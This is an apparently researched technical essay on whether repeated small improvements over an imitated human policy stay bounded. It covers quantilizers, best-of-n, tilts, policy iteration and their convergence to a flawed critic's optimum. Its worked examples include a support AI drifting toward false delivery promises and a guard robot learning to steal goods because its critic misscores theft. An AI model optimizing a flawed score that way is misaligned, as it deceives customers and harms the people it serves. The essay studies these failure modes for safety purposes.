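# Repeated small improvements on a human policy: when they add up to full optimization, and what could bound them

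## One step of improvement on human behaviour

Developers train many AI systems to imitate examples of human behaviour, then train them further to do somewhat better than the people did. They can repeat the process, using each improved model as the new starting point. Each pass may change the behaviour only a little, which is much of the appeal, because a system that acts almost as a person would is easier to predict than one that searches freely for whatever earns the highest score. It is harder to tell whether the system stays close to human behaviour after many small passes, but the effect of a single pass is simple enough to calculate exactly.

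A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Suppose a customer messages a furniture shop to say that her sofa is late. Her message is the situation, and the staff's possible replies are the actions. The staff give the tracking status 60% of the time, check with the warehouse 30% of the time, offer a voucher 9% of the time, and promise delivery tomorrow without checking anything 1% of the time. These four probabilities are the *original human policy* for this message. The term also covers the first model that imitates the staff, if it does so accurately.

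To improve on the staff, the shop needs a *critic*, which is anything that scores actions or outcomes and so determines what counts as better. Suppose the critic predicts how satisfied the customer will be a minute after reading the reply. It ranks the four replies in the order just given, with the false promise highest, because the customer won't yet have found out that it is false. This critic is deliberately flawed because critics usually only approximate what their builders want, and problems start where the two differ.

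The shop uses the critic to select better replies. It then uses *distillation*, which means training a new model to reproduce the improved behaviour without the search or selection that produced it. One improvement step followed by one distillation is a *round*.

Two numbers measure how far a new policy $\pi$ has moved from the original human policy $\pi_0$. The *density ratio* of an action is how many times more likely it is under the new policy, so a reply that goes from 1% to 10% has a density ratio of 10. The *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence) is the average logarithm of that ratio under the new policy:

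$$D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_a \pi(a)\,\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

KL divergence is an average, so it can stay small even when a rare action becomes much more likely. The density ratio is therefore a better measure for rare harms. If a new policy raises the chance of some disastrous action from one in a million to one in a thousand and keeps everything else in proportion, the density ratio of that action is 1,000, while the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms).

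### The quantilizer

A system that maximizes the critic's score sends the false promise every time. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a milder rule, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) outlines. A quantilizer sorts the actions by score, keeps the top fraction $q$ of the human policy's probability, and picks at random within that fraction, in proportion to how often people choose each action. With $q = 0.1$, the voucher (9%) and the promise (1%) make up the top tenth, so the quantilizer offers the voucher 90% of the time and makes the promise 10% of the time.

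The guarantee follows almost at once. As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, sets it out, the quantilizer divides the human probability of each action it keeps by $q$ and drops the rest to zero (an action that straddles the cut-off gets what is left over). No density ratio can then exceed $1/q$. Now let $c(a)\ge 0$ be any cost of an action that the critic overlooks. Since $\pi_q(a)\le \pi_0(a)/q$ for every action,

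$$\sum_a \pi_q(a)\,c(a)\;\le\;\frac{1}{q}\sum_a \pi_0(a)\,c(a)$$

Quantilizing multiplies expected harm by at most $1/q$, which is 10 for $q = 0.1$ and 100 for $q = 0.01$. If each false promise costs the shop 50 euros in refunds and goodwill, the staff cost it an average of 0.50 euros per message, the quantilizer 5 euros and the maximizer 50 euros. The quantilizer reaches the tenfold limit in this example because all the harm comes from the top-scoring tenth of messages. If the harm were unrelated to the score, the quantilizer would cause no more harm than the staff.

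The argument holds for every cost function at once, so nobody has to list the possible harms in advance. This is the main reason to think such a step is safer than maximizing. In MIRI's example, a system with the goal of curing cancer might reduce cancer rates by increasing some other fatal illness. A maximizer does this if it scores best, however bizarre it is. A quantilizer would hardly ever do it, because it does so at most $1/q$ times as often as people would.

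A maximizer has no comparable limit. Carey restates a theorem by Taylor that if a strategy gives any probability to an action outside the demonstrations, some hidden loss that fits the demonstrations makes its performance arbitrarily bad. The quantilizer also earns the highest expected score among all policies with density ratios of at most $1/q$.

### Best-of-n sampling

Few developers run a quantilizer, but a similar method used in practice is *best-of-n sampling*, which draws $n$ answers from the model, scores them all, and returns the best. This caps the density ratio at $n$, because an answer can be returned only if it is among the draws, and the chance that it appears at least once in $n$ draws is at most $n$ times its chance of appearing in one.

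The exact probabilities are known too. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, show that an answer's probability under best-of-n is $F^n - F_-^n$, where $F$ is the chance that one draw scores no higher than that answer and $F_-$ the chance that it scores strictly lower (they assume that no two answers tie). For the shop the arithmetic gives:

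| Reply, from lowest score to highest | Staff | Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | Best of 10 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the tracking status | 60% | 0% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Checks with the warehouse | 30% | 0% | 34.3% | 0% |
| Offers a voucher | 9% | 90% | 55.6% | 0% |
| Promises delivery tomorrow | 1% | 10% | 9.6% | 100% |
| Largest density ratio | 1 | 10 | 9.6 | 100 |
| KL divergence (nats) | 0 | 2.30 | 1.25 | 4.61 |

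Best-of-10 makes the false promise about as often as the 0.1-quantilizer does, but it changes the probabilities of answers gradually, whereas the quantilizer multiplies each by either ten or zero. When there are very many possible answers, each with a small probability, best-of-$n$ makes an answer better than a share $u$ of the human policy's answers $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works through a case of this kind. With $n = 10$, a middling answer ($u = 0.5$) becomes about fifty times rarer, one at the 90th percentile becomes nearly four times as common, and only the very best answers approach the full factor of ten.

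The literature long used the formula $\log n - (n-1)/n$ for the KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that this is only an upper bound. For $n = 10$ it gives 1.40 nats, while the true value in the shop example is 1.25. With two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without bound as $n$ increases.

A larger $n$ brings the rule closer to a maximizer. At $n = 100$ the shop's model makes the false promise 63% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses the same $n u^{n-1}$ weighting to study when the true value of the selected answers starts to fall as $n$ grows. Each increase in $n$ moves probability towards the answers with the top scores, and if those answers are worse than their scores suggest, increasing $n$ eventually makes the selected answers worse.

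One more rule matters for what follows, because it is what a common form of reinforcement learning aims at when it charges the model for its KL divergence from a reference policy. A *tilt* multiplies each option's probability by the exponential of its score times a step size, then rescales the results so that they sum to one:

$$\pi(a)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a)\,e^{\eta\, r(a)}$$

Here $r(a)$ is the score and $\eta$ is the step size. If scores run from 0 to 1, no density ratio exceeds $e^{\eta}$, so a step size of about 2.3 gives the same cap of ten. Balasundaram and Rameshwar identify the reward distributions for which a tilt and best-of-n coincide exactly. This section needs only the weaker fact that all three rules reweight a base policy, with a limit on how much they can do so in a single step.

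### What the guarantee rests on

The limit is a multiple of the harm that people already do, so it is useful only where that harm is rare. If staff cause some disaster once in a million messages, a 0.1-quantilizer causes it at most once in 100,000. If they cause it once in twenty, the limit is one in two. To state this condition precisely, Carey calls demonstrations *k-adequate* if the expected loss that the score leaves out is at most $k$ under the human policy. The quantilizer's expected loss of this kind is then at most $k/q$.

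The proof also requires that the effects the critic misses be costs, not benefits. Suppose that staff who check with the warehouse also catch orders with a wrong address, and that no score records this. The quantilizer in the table never checks with the warehouse, so it loses this benefit. Carey extends the guarantee to hidden benefits of limited size, though an extra term weakens it. If hidden costs and benefits may both be unlimited, only exact imitation keeps any guarantee.

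The base must also match actual human behaviour. Developers have only a sample of what people did and a network fitted to that sample. The network may give some probability to things no person would do, and a cap of ten times that probability doesn't protect against them. Carey names both the finite sample and the imperfect fit as reasons why a trained quantilizer may do worse than the theorem, and tested how much they matter on three simulated tasks with deliberately faulty scores. In one, a hopping robot was scored on leaning forward when the aim was to hop far.

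Ordinary reinforcement learning gamed the score in all three tasks, and the quantilizers beat it on the true objective each time. Compared with plain imitation, the strictest quantilizer ($q = 0.01$) did clearly better on the hopping task, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two. The theorem applied only to one of those two, a pinball game, and it limits losses without guaranteeing a gain.

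### From one step to a loop

Best-of-n takes $n$ times as much computation per answer as a single draw, so developers have an incentive to distil it into a model that needs only one draw. Beirami and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 2 was trained on best-of-n outputs. *BOND* (2024) makes the best-of-n distribution the training target. It estimates an answer's rank by drawing a few other answers from the base model and counting how many score no higher. After distillation, one draw from the new model is roughly as good as the best of $n$ from the old one, and the developer can then draw $n$ answers from the new model and repeat the process.

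Saha, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran this loop in *Long-Horizon Multi-Object Rearrangement via Distilled Tree Search over Continuous Actions*. They trained a simulated robot arm to pack every object on a table into a shelf, which requires planning ahead because a careless early placement leaves no room later. Their starting policy could only pick up and place single objects. They improved on it with a tree search, in which the policy proposed actions, a physics simulator played them out, and the search spent more effort on the branches that went well. The team then trained the policy on the feasible actions from the search, trained a critic to predict which actions lead to success, and searched again with both.

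On 15 arrangements not seen in training, the policy without search or critic succeeded 13.3% of the time at the start, 20.0% after one round of distillation and 46.7% after two. These rates represent only two, three and seven successes, so the exact sizes of the jumps deserve little weight. When the final system also used best-of-n, sampling several actions at each step and taking the one with the highest critic score, it succeeded 80.0% of the time.

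The starting policy came from scripted routines that generated grasps and placements, not from people, so the result demonstrates the loop but leaves open how it behaves when it starts from human behaviour. The team did not set out to measure harm, though they warn that a misaligned measure of progress can bias the search. They used the original examples only for the first training, which matters more than the percentages. Each search took its proposals from the latest policy, and nothing in the procedure pulled that policy back towards the first.

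The team also retrained the critic between rounds. A *frozen critic* stays the same in every round. Developers recompute a *re-evaluated critic* each round, under the same reward, so that it gives the value of taking an action and then following the current policy. Developers also choose whether to measure each round's permitted change from the previous round's policy (*re-centring*) or from the original human policy (*anchoring*).

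A loop is *bounded* if its density ratio to the original human policy stays under a fixed limit, however many rounds the developer runs. The limit must be low enough to be useful. In the shop, even the maximizer's ratio stops at 100, because the rarest reply on the list has a probability of 1%. Most paragraphs a language model could write are so improbable that the corresponding figure would be astronomical. A quantilizer with $q = 0.1$, run once on the staff's replies, meets the definition with a limit of ten. However, its guarantee is relative to the policy it draws from. In the second round, that policy is a model that already promises delivery tomorrow in one reply out of ten, and the open question is what limit, if any, still holds relative to the staff's original replies.

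## Why the loop is policy iteration and where it ends

A loop of improvement rounds has a known destination. Control theorists have studied it since 1960 under the name *policy iteration*, and they proved that it ends at the policy with the highest score. For a model that starts by imitating people, the argument runs as follows:

1. In each round, the improvement step raises the critic's score whenever a higher score is possible.
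2. Distillation preserves the improvement.
3. The developer re-evaluates the critic after each round, under the same reward.
4. Rounds continue until they no longer change the policy.

If all four premises hold, the loop ends at the critic's optimum, the policy with the highest total score over the whole course of events. The human policy determines where the loop starts and affects how long it takes, but doesn't affect where it ends. The size of each step doesn't change the endpoint either, although the first premise must be stated more precisely when steps are very small.

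Real loops meet these premises imperfectly. Distillation loses some of the improvement, and people who judge each round afresh may not apply the same reward every time. The exact case still comes first because it shows where the loop leads when the premises hold.

### Howard's algorithm

Policy iteration applies to sequences of decisions. In each state $s$ the system takes an action $a$, collects a reward $r(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'|s,a)$. A discount $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. This setting is called a *Markov decision process*.

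The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the total discounted reward to expect from state $s$ under the policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the total to expect from taking action $a$ once and following $\pi$ afterwards:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V^\pi(s'),\qquad V^\pi(s)=\sum_a\pi(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)$$

A re-evaluated critic is an estimate of $Q^\pi$ for whatever policy is current.

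Ronald Howard published policy iteration in 1960. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), he wanted an alternative to value iteration, an older method that improves the numbers $V(s)$ directly and converges slowly when a problem has no fixed end. He tried his method on a toymaker's production, taxi dispatch in a city with three zones, and the question of when to replace a car.

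The algorithm first computes the value of the current policy in every state by solving a system of linear equations, one per state. It then switches each state to the action with the highest action value, keeping the old action if it ties for the top. This second step is called the *greedy* step. The algorithm repeats both steps until the greedy step changes nothing. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, note that this happens if and only if the policy is optimal. The algorithm can start from any policy, though the *Policy Iteration* section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* advises starting close to the optimum. Competent human behaviour is often the closest start available.

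It isn't obvious that the greedy step helps. It picks actions by their value under the *old* policy, and the system won't follow the old policy afterwards. The *policy improvement theorem* settles the matter. Suppose that in every state the new policy $\pi'$ does at least as well as $\pi$ when judged by the old action values:

$$\sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,Q^\pi(s,a)\;\ge\;V^\pi(s)\quad\text{for every } s$$

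Then $V^{\pi'}(s)\ge V^\pi(s)$ in every state. To prove it, follow the new policy for one move and then go back to the old one. By assumption this is no worse than following the old policy throughout. The same holds at the state reached after that move, so following the new policy for two moves is no worse than following it for one, and so on:

$$V^\pi(s_0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0+\gamma V^\pi(s_1)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2V^\pi(s_2)\big]\;\le\;\cdots\;\le\;V^{\pi'}(s_0)$$

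After $n$ moves the leftover old-policy term has weight $\gamma^n$, which shrinks to nothing.

The same chain with the inequalities reversed shows that the stopping point is optimal. If no action in any state improves on the current policy's value, then following another policy for one move can't help, nor can following it for two moves or any larger number, so no other policy does better from any state.

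The algorithm must also reach this point. After the first greedy step, the policy picks one action in each state, and with finitely many states and actions there are only finitely many such policies. Every change makes the policy strictly better in at least one state and worse in none, so no policy can repeat, and the changes must eventually stop.

### A plan that takes two rounds to find

The furniture shop example involved only one decision. With two decisions in a row, the theorem has an easily missed consequence.

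Suppose a security robot imitates human guards who sometimes find a storeroom unlocked. A guard can *report* it, which scores 5 and ends the episode, or *enter*. Once inside, a guard can *leave*, which scores 0, or *take* the goods. The critic counts taken goods as recovered property and scores taking them at 20, but its true value is −100. The critic's other scores are correct. Human guards enter 10% of the time and, once inside, take the goods 5% of the time. No discount is needed because the episode lasts at most two moves.

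By the critic's score, a guard who enters earns an average of $0.05\times20=1$, less than the 5 for reporting, so the first greedy round makes the robot report every time. That round also changes what the robot would do inside the storeroom, where taking (20) beats leaving (0), but nobody sees this change because the robot no longer goes in.

In the second round, the developer re-evaluates the critic. Entering is now worth 20, because the current policy always takes the goods once inside. The robot enters and takes them. A third round changes nothing, and the algorithm stops.

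| Policy | Enters | Takes, if inside | Critic's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human guards | 10% | 5% | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| After greedy round 1 | 0% | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| After greedy round 2 | 100% | 100% | 20 | −100 |

After the first round, the robot achieves higher true value than the guards and no longer does the one thing that made them risky. Someone watching at this stage would have good reason to approve another round of the same size under the same reward. But the first round also made the robot certain to take the goods if it ever got inside, which set up the bad outcome of the second round.

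Suppose the developer keeps the guards' action values and never updates them. Entering stays at 1 and reporting at 5, however often the greedy step runs. The loop stops after one round, at the policy that chooses the best action assuming guards will handle whatever comes next. With this frozen critic, the loop can't reach the two-move plan, because that requires re-evaluating the actions under the new policy. Longer plans can take more rounds, because each move becomes attractive only after the policy has adopted the move that follows it.

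This protection depends on what the developer freezes. The guards' action values are calculated on the assumption that a guard also acts next, which keeps the score of entering low. A frozen critic that scores finished episodes makes no such assumption, so it gives "enter, then take" a score of 20 from the start. Since guards do this in 0.5% of cases, selection among whole episodes favours it in the first round. In a problem with only one decision, such as the choice of a reply in the furniture shop, nothing follows the action, so a frozen critic and a re-evaluated one give the same scores. The third premise then holds without any work by the developer.

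Search inside a round can also undo the protection. If the robot looks two moves ahead before it acts, it finds the score of 20 in round one, even if it uses the guards' frozen values to score the states where its search stops. *Learning and Planning in Complex Action Spaces* (Hubert, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2021) describes tree search as carrying out several small rounds of policy iteration within a single decision. Freezing the critic therefore still lets the robot plan to the full depth of its search, and only beyond that does it rely on an assumption about what people would do.

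### How many rounds it takes

Policy iteration usually takes very few rounds. A problem with 50 states and 50 actions in each has $50^{50}$ policies, or about $10^{85}$, yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* puts the number of rounds at a handful. In *Dynamic Programming Through the Lens of Semismooth Newton-Type Methods (Extended Version)*, Gargiani, Zanelli and colleagues (2022) also report few rounds across problems in control and operations research, even when the number of possible policies is enormous.

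The usual explanation is that policy iteration is Newton's method in disguise. Newton's method solves a hard equation by replacing the curve with its tangent line at the current guess, jumping to the point where the line gives the solution, and starting again from there. The equation in question here is the *Bellman equation*, which the optimal values satisfy:

$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)V(s')\Big]$$

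The link is easy to see in a game with a single state. A player can cash out for 5, which ends the game, or play on for a reward of 1, after which the game continues with probability 0.9. The optimal value solves $V=\max(5,\;1+0.9V)$. As a function of $V$, the right-hand side is two straight lines that meet at a kink.

The policy of always cashing out is worth 5. Playing one turn and then cashing out is worth $1+0.9\times5=5.5$, so the greedy step switches to playing. Evaluating the new policy means solving $V=1+0.9V$ exactly, which gives 10, the optimum, after one round. Value iteration instead feeds each value back into the equation, giving 5, 5.5, 5.95 and so on, and reaches only 9.39 after twenty updates.

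The same thing happens with many states. The greedy step picks the linear piece that touches the curve at the current values, and the evaluation step solves that piece. The ordinary theory of Newton's method doesn't quite apply, because the curve has no unique tangent at its kinks. *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* (2023) credits Puterman and Brumelle with showing how policy iteration avoids this problem. Gargiani and colleagues prove that the algorithm is the version of Newton's method for functions with kinks, and that near the solution the error after each round is at most proportional to the square of the previous error. An error of a hundredth can become about a ten-thousandth, then about a hundred-millionth.

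Dimitri Bertsekas, a control theorist, goes further and argues that one Newton step from a well-chosen starting policy already comes close to the optimum. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) objects that there is no general rule for identifying a well-chosen starting policy, and that the support for the claim is mostly experimental. It adds that a better starting policy need not give a better result after one step. In the guards example, one step from the starting policy isn't enough.

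There are guarantees as well as experience. Scherrer (2013), in *Improved and Generalized Upper Bounds on the Complexity of Policy Iteration*, shows that the number of rounds is at most of the order of

$$\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

where $m$ is the total number of actions, counted over all states. For a fixed discount this grows only in proportion to $m$, while the number of policies grows exponentially.

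The bound becomes useless when the discount can be arbitrarily close to 1, and some problems take far more rounds. Zhong and Ye constructed problems without chance in which successive policies count upwards in binary, so each additional digit doubles the number of rounds. This disproved a long-standing conjecture, restated in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij, 2025), that the number of rounds in such problems never exceeds the number of available actions. Zhong and Ye's discounted version has at most two actions per state and uses about 118 states per digit.

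These constructions are not a reason for comfort. The discount in that family differs from 1 by less than one part in $4^N$, where $N$ is the number of states, so rewards in the extremely distant future count almost in full. Small random changes to the rewards also remove many of the slow cases. Asadi and colleagues cite a proof that, with such changes, policy iteration is fast on average on problems without chance, though a slow family remains when outcomes are random. Even a slow run isn't safe, because the score still rises along the way and the end point is the same.

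Developers of large systems can't evaluate a policy exactly, so they update the critic for a while and then improve the policy. This is called *modified policy iteration*, and *Bridging the Gap between Newton-Raphson Method and Regularized Policy Iteration* describes it as a scale. With one evaluation update per round it is value iteration, and as the number of updates grows it approaches Howard's algorithm. Both ends lead to the same optimum, so partial re-evaluation mainly makes the process take longer, provided the updates continue and the system can store a separate value for every state.

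### Improvement without greed

Someone who wants a model to act "slightly better than people" would not take a greedy step. Best-of-n sampling and the tilt are much milder, since both leave some probability on actions other than the best one. The improvement theorem still applies to them, because it requires only that the new policy's average action value, computed with the old $Q^\pi$, be at least the old average in every state. Moving a little probability from a worse action to a better one satisfies this condition.

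*An operator view of policy gradient methods* (Ghosh, Machado and Le Roux, 2020) splits each round of such methods into two steps. An *improvement operator* $\mathcal{I}$ turns the current policy into a better one, which the model may be unable to represent exactly. A *projection operator* $\mathcal{P}$ then finds the closest policy that the model can represent. These operators correspond to the improvement and distillation steps of the loop.

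Their basic improvement operator multiplies the probability of each possible course of events by its total reward $R$, which they assume to be positive, and rescales. The expected reward $J$ then becomes

$$J(\mathcal{I}\pi)=J(\pi)\left(1+\frac{\mathrm{Var}_\pi(R)}{(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R])^2}\right)$$

so the gain depends entirely on how much the rewards vary. For the human guards, the expected score is 4.6 and the variance is 3.34, and one such step raises the score to about 5.3. (One of the guards' scores is zero, but the arithmetic still works.) The true value meanwhile falls from 4.0 to about 2.7, because the share of cases in which someone takes the goods rises from 0.5% to 2.2%. The operator weights whole episodes, so it needs no second round to find the two-move plan.

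The formula also shows how a loop can stall. A policy that does nearly the same thing every time, in an environment without chance, has almost no variance and gains almost nothing. Howard's algorithm updates every state, whether or not the policy visits it. But in the greedy version of the storeroom example, a developer who distils only from situations the improved robot actually meets would collect no data from inside the storeroom after round one. If the robot's behaviour there stayed the same, taking would remain at 5%, entering would remain worth 1, and the loop would stop at reporting. A milder step can improve the policy further than a greedy one because the robot still enters occasionally, so the developer keeps collecting data from inside.

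Ghosh and colleagues also show that gentle and greedy steps lie on a single scale, set by the power to which the action values are raised before multiplying. With an exponent of 1, actions gain probability in proportion to their value. As the exponent grows, probability concentrates on the highest-valued action, and in the limit the operator is the greedy step. The tilt belongs to the same family, and with action values as its scores, it is the improvement operator of MPO, a reinforcement learning method. More generally, reweighting by any positive, increasing function of the reward improves the policy before projection.

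Projection is the weaker half of the loop. It can cancel the whole gain, and a very aggressive improvement that the model can't represent may leave it worse off than a modest one that it can. With the basic operator, however, if distillation brings the model closer to the improved policy than the old policy was, the new model has a higher expected reward than the old one. Whether that is reassuring or unsettling depends on what the critic rewards. "Closer" means a lower KL divergence, averaged over the states that the old policy visits, with more weight on states of high value. Distillation can therefore satisfy the second premise even if the copy is far from perfect.

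Large systems already work this way. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play board games and Atari games, searches ahead from each position, and its developers train its network to reproduce the policy the search produces. In the notation of Ghosh's group, the search is $\mathcal{I}$ and the training is $\mathcal{P}$. Hubert and colleagues extended the program to problems with too many actions to list, such as controlling the joints of a simulated body, where the search can evaluate only a sample of actions. They prove that the improved policy built from a sample approaches the full improved policy as the sample grows, and they found that performance in Go stayed high when the search evaluated only a small fraction of the legal moves. These results matter for language models, which cannot list every paragraph they might write.

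### Why gentle steps still reach the optimum

Improving in every round does not guarantee that a policy becomes optimal. Howard's argument relied on there being finitely many policies, but there are infinitely many when policies can mix actions with different probabilities. The gains could then shrink so quickly that they never add up to much. If the robot's chance of entering rose by one percentage point, then by half a point, then by a quarter, and so on, it would keep rising but never pass 12%. The first premise has to rule this out. For gentle steps, it must require that the push towards better actions does not fade while better actions remain.

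For one widely used method, there is a proof that it doesn't fade. *Reward-weighted regression* has the current policy act, then trains a new policy to imitate those actions, giving each example a weight equal to the reward that followed. It is close to ordinary imitation, in that the model only ever copies things that its predecessor did. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, show that a round amounts to

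$$\pi_{n+1}(a|s)=\frac{Q^{\pi_n}(s,a)}{V^{\pi_n}(s)}\,\pi_n(a|s)$$

An action worth 10% more than the current average becomes 10% more likely.

Each round improves the policy. Under the old action values, the new policy's expected value in a given state is $\mathbb{E}[Q^2]/\mathbb{E}[Q]$, while the old policy's is $\mathbb{E}[Q]$. The average of a square is never less than the square of the average, because the difference is the variance, so the new policy does at least as well in every state by the old action values. By the policy improvement theorem, its true value is then also at least as high in every state.

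For convergence, compare two actions $a$ and $b$ in the same state. Let $\rho_n$ be the probability of $a$ divided by the probability of $b$ after $n$ rounds, and let $k_i$ be the action value of $a$ divided by that of $b$ under the policy of round $i$. Every round multiplies the first ratio by the second, so

$$\rho_n=\rho_0\,k_0\,k_1\cdots k_{n-1}$$

The values rise from round to round but can't exceed the maximum possible reward, so they converge. If $a$ is worse than $b$ in the limit, then from some round onwards each $k_i$ lies below a fixed number less than 1, and the probability of $a$ goes to zero. The limiting policy therefore uses only the best actions according to its own values. This is the stopping condition of Howard's algorithm, so the limit is a global optimum.

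Gentle updates take longer to converge. With finitely many states and actions, the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round in the long run, and Štrupl and colleagues give an example in which it shrinks no faster than that. This is much slower than Newton's method near the solution. Štrupl and colleagues also ran the update in a small grid world of four rooms, where the policy must get from one corner to the opposite one. Over 100 runs from different random starting policies, performance rose smoothly to the optimum.

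The theorem has assumptions, and some are demanding:

- The developer knows the action values exactly, and the policy can hold a separate set of probabilities for every state. With a neural network in place of such a table, the most that the paper's authors expect is a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change improves.
- The starting policy gives every action some probability. Imitation can never bring back an action with a probability of exactly zero.
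- The discount is below 1, and all rewards are positive.

The last assumption is mild because the developer can add a constant to every reward, but doing so slows the loop. If two replies score 2 and 1, the ratio of their probabilities doubles every round. If the developer adds 10 to both scores, the ratio grows by a factor of only 12/11 per round, so doubling takes eight rounds.

Other ways of making rewards positive can change which policy the loop ends at. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 1, and another gives 2 with probability one third and 0 otherwise. The first is better on average (1 against 0.67). Štrupl and colleagues apply an exponential, replacing each reward $r$ with $3^r$. The first action now scores 3 and the second scores $\tfrac{2}{3}\times1+\tfrac{1}{3}\times9\approx3.67$, so the loop ends at the second. This happens because they take the exponential of each outcome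 before averaging. A tilt that takes the exponential of an action value, which is already an average, preserves the ranking of the actions.

The storeroom example does not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because it has no discount and contains a score of zero. Setting the discount at 0.99 and adding a small constant to the reward at every moment, including those after the episode ends, fixes both problems. The constant adds the same total to every policy, and entering and taking the goods still beats reporting, by 19.8 to 5. The guards sometimes enter and sometimes take the goods, so the starting policy gives both actions some probability. If the developer re-evaluates the critic each round, the robot's probability of entering and taking the goods approaches 100%, even though each version only imitates its predecessor with a little more weight on what scored well.

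## How small steps add up when each starts from the last

The convergence proof applies to infinitely many rounds, but developers run only finitely many. With re-centring, even five or ten slight steps add up to more than a slight departure from the people the model imitates, because each step is measured from the previous round's policy. For the tilt, best-of-n sampling and the quantilizer, we can calculate the total change exactly, and it grows quickly with the number of rounds.

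### Tilts add up

Suppose a frozen critic gives each option $a$ the score $r(a)$, and every round applies a tilt of size $h$ to the policy from the round before:

$$\pi_1\propto\pi_0\,e^{hr},\qquad \pi_2\propto\pi_1\,e^{hr}\propto\pi_0\,e^{2hr},\qquad\ldots,\qquad \pi_K\propto\pi_0\,e^{Khr}$$

Rescaling multiplies every probability by the same number, so it doesn't change their ratios, and rescaling once at the end gives the same result as rescaling after each of the $K$ tilts. Therefore $K$ tilts of size $h$ produce exactly the same policy as a single tilt of size $Kh$ from the original human policy. For example, a hundred tilts of size 0.01 are equivalent to one tilt of size 1.

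A tilt also maximizes the expected score minus a penalty, which is the KL divergence from the starting policy multiplied by a weight $\lambda=1/h$. *Stochastic MeanFlow Policies* (2026) uses this update with re-evaluated action values as the scores, and attributes its stability to each policy staying close to the one before. Each round does keep the policy close to the previous one, but with a frozen critic, $K$ rounds with penalty weight $\lambda$ give the same policy as one round from the original human policy with weight $\lambda/K$. For example, 50 rounds with a weight of 10 give the same policy as one round with a weight of 0.2.

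If the developer re-evaluates the critic each round, the exponent becomes $h$ times the sum of the successive scores, $Q^{\pi_0}+Q^{\pi_1}+\cdots$. The steps still add up, but an action's low scores from early rounds continue to count against it in later ones.

The storeroom example shows how fast this goes. Let the critic score whole episodes: 5 for reporting, 0 for entering and leaving, and 20 for entering and taking the goods. The guards do these 90%, 9.5% and 0.5% of the time. With tilts of size 0.1:

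| Round | Enters and takes | Critic's score | True value | KL from previous round | KL from the guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (guards) | 0.5% | 4.6 | 4.0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.3% | 5.0 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 9.7% | 6.3 | −5.4 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 33% | 9.8 | −29.5 | 0.20 | 1.14 |
| 4 | 69% | 15.3 | −67.3 | 0.27 | 3.05 |
| 5 | 91% | 18.6 | −90.4 | 0.14 | 4.52 |

Each round multiplies the odds of taking the goods, relative to reporting, by $e^{0.1\times(20-5)}$, or about 4.5. The odds start at 1 to 180, so taking becomes more likely than reporting in the fourth round. The multiplier is constant, but the probability of taking rises slowly at first and faster later. The first round adds about two percentage points, and the fourth adds 36.

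The rarity of an action among humans offers little protection, because the number of rounds needed to make it likely grows only with the logarithm of that rarity. If the guards had taken the goods a million times less often, the robot would reach the same odds of taking them about nine rounds later.

### Why whole episodes need no re-evaluation

The critic in this table never changes, but the loop still finds the two-move plan because a finished episode gets the same score whichever policy produced it.

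The result is very different if the developer instead tilts individual actions with the same step size. If the developer uses the guards' frozen action values, the chance that the robot enters and takes the goods rises to 3.5% after two rounds, because the robot becomes likelier to take them once inside, then falls to 1.5% after five, because it enters less and less. If the developer re-evaluates the action values each round, the chance is 5.4% after two rounds and 79% after five. Scoring whole episodes gives 91%, more than re-evaluation does here, without updating the critic. This matters for language models because the critics in best-of-n work usually score complete answers.

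### Repeated selection multiplies

Best-of-n sampling accumulates faster than tilting. If one draw from the old model has probability $F$ of scoring no higher than some answer, one draw from a new model perfectly distilled from best-of-n has probability $F^n$. A second round gives $F^{n^2}$, and after $k$ rounds the exponent is $n^k$. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are therefore equivalent to taking the best of 1,024 draws from the original model, as in a knockout tournament with 1,024 entrants.

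In the furniture shop, the chance of the false promise is then $1-0.99^{2^k}$ after $k$ rounds of best-of-2. The last two columns of the next table describe a model with many possible answers, each improbable.

| Rounds of best-of-2 | Equivalent single selection | False promise in the shop | Sum of KL between successive rounds | KL from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | best of 2 | 2.0% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
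| 2 | best of 4 | 3.9% | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| 4 | best of 16 | 14.9% | 0.77 | 1.84 |
| 6 | best of 64 | 47.4% | 1.16 | 3.17 |
| 8 | best of 256 | 92.4% | 1.55 | 4.55 |
| 10 | best of 1,024 | over 99.9% | 1.93 | 5.93 |

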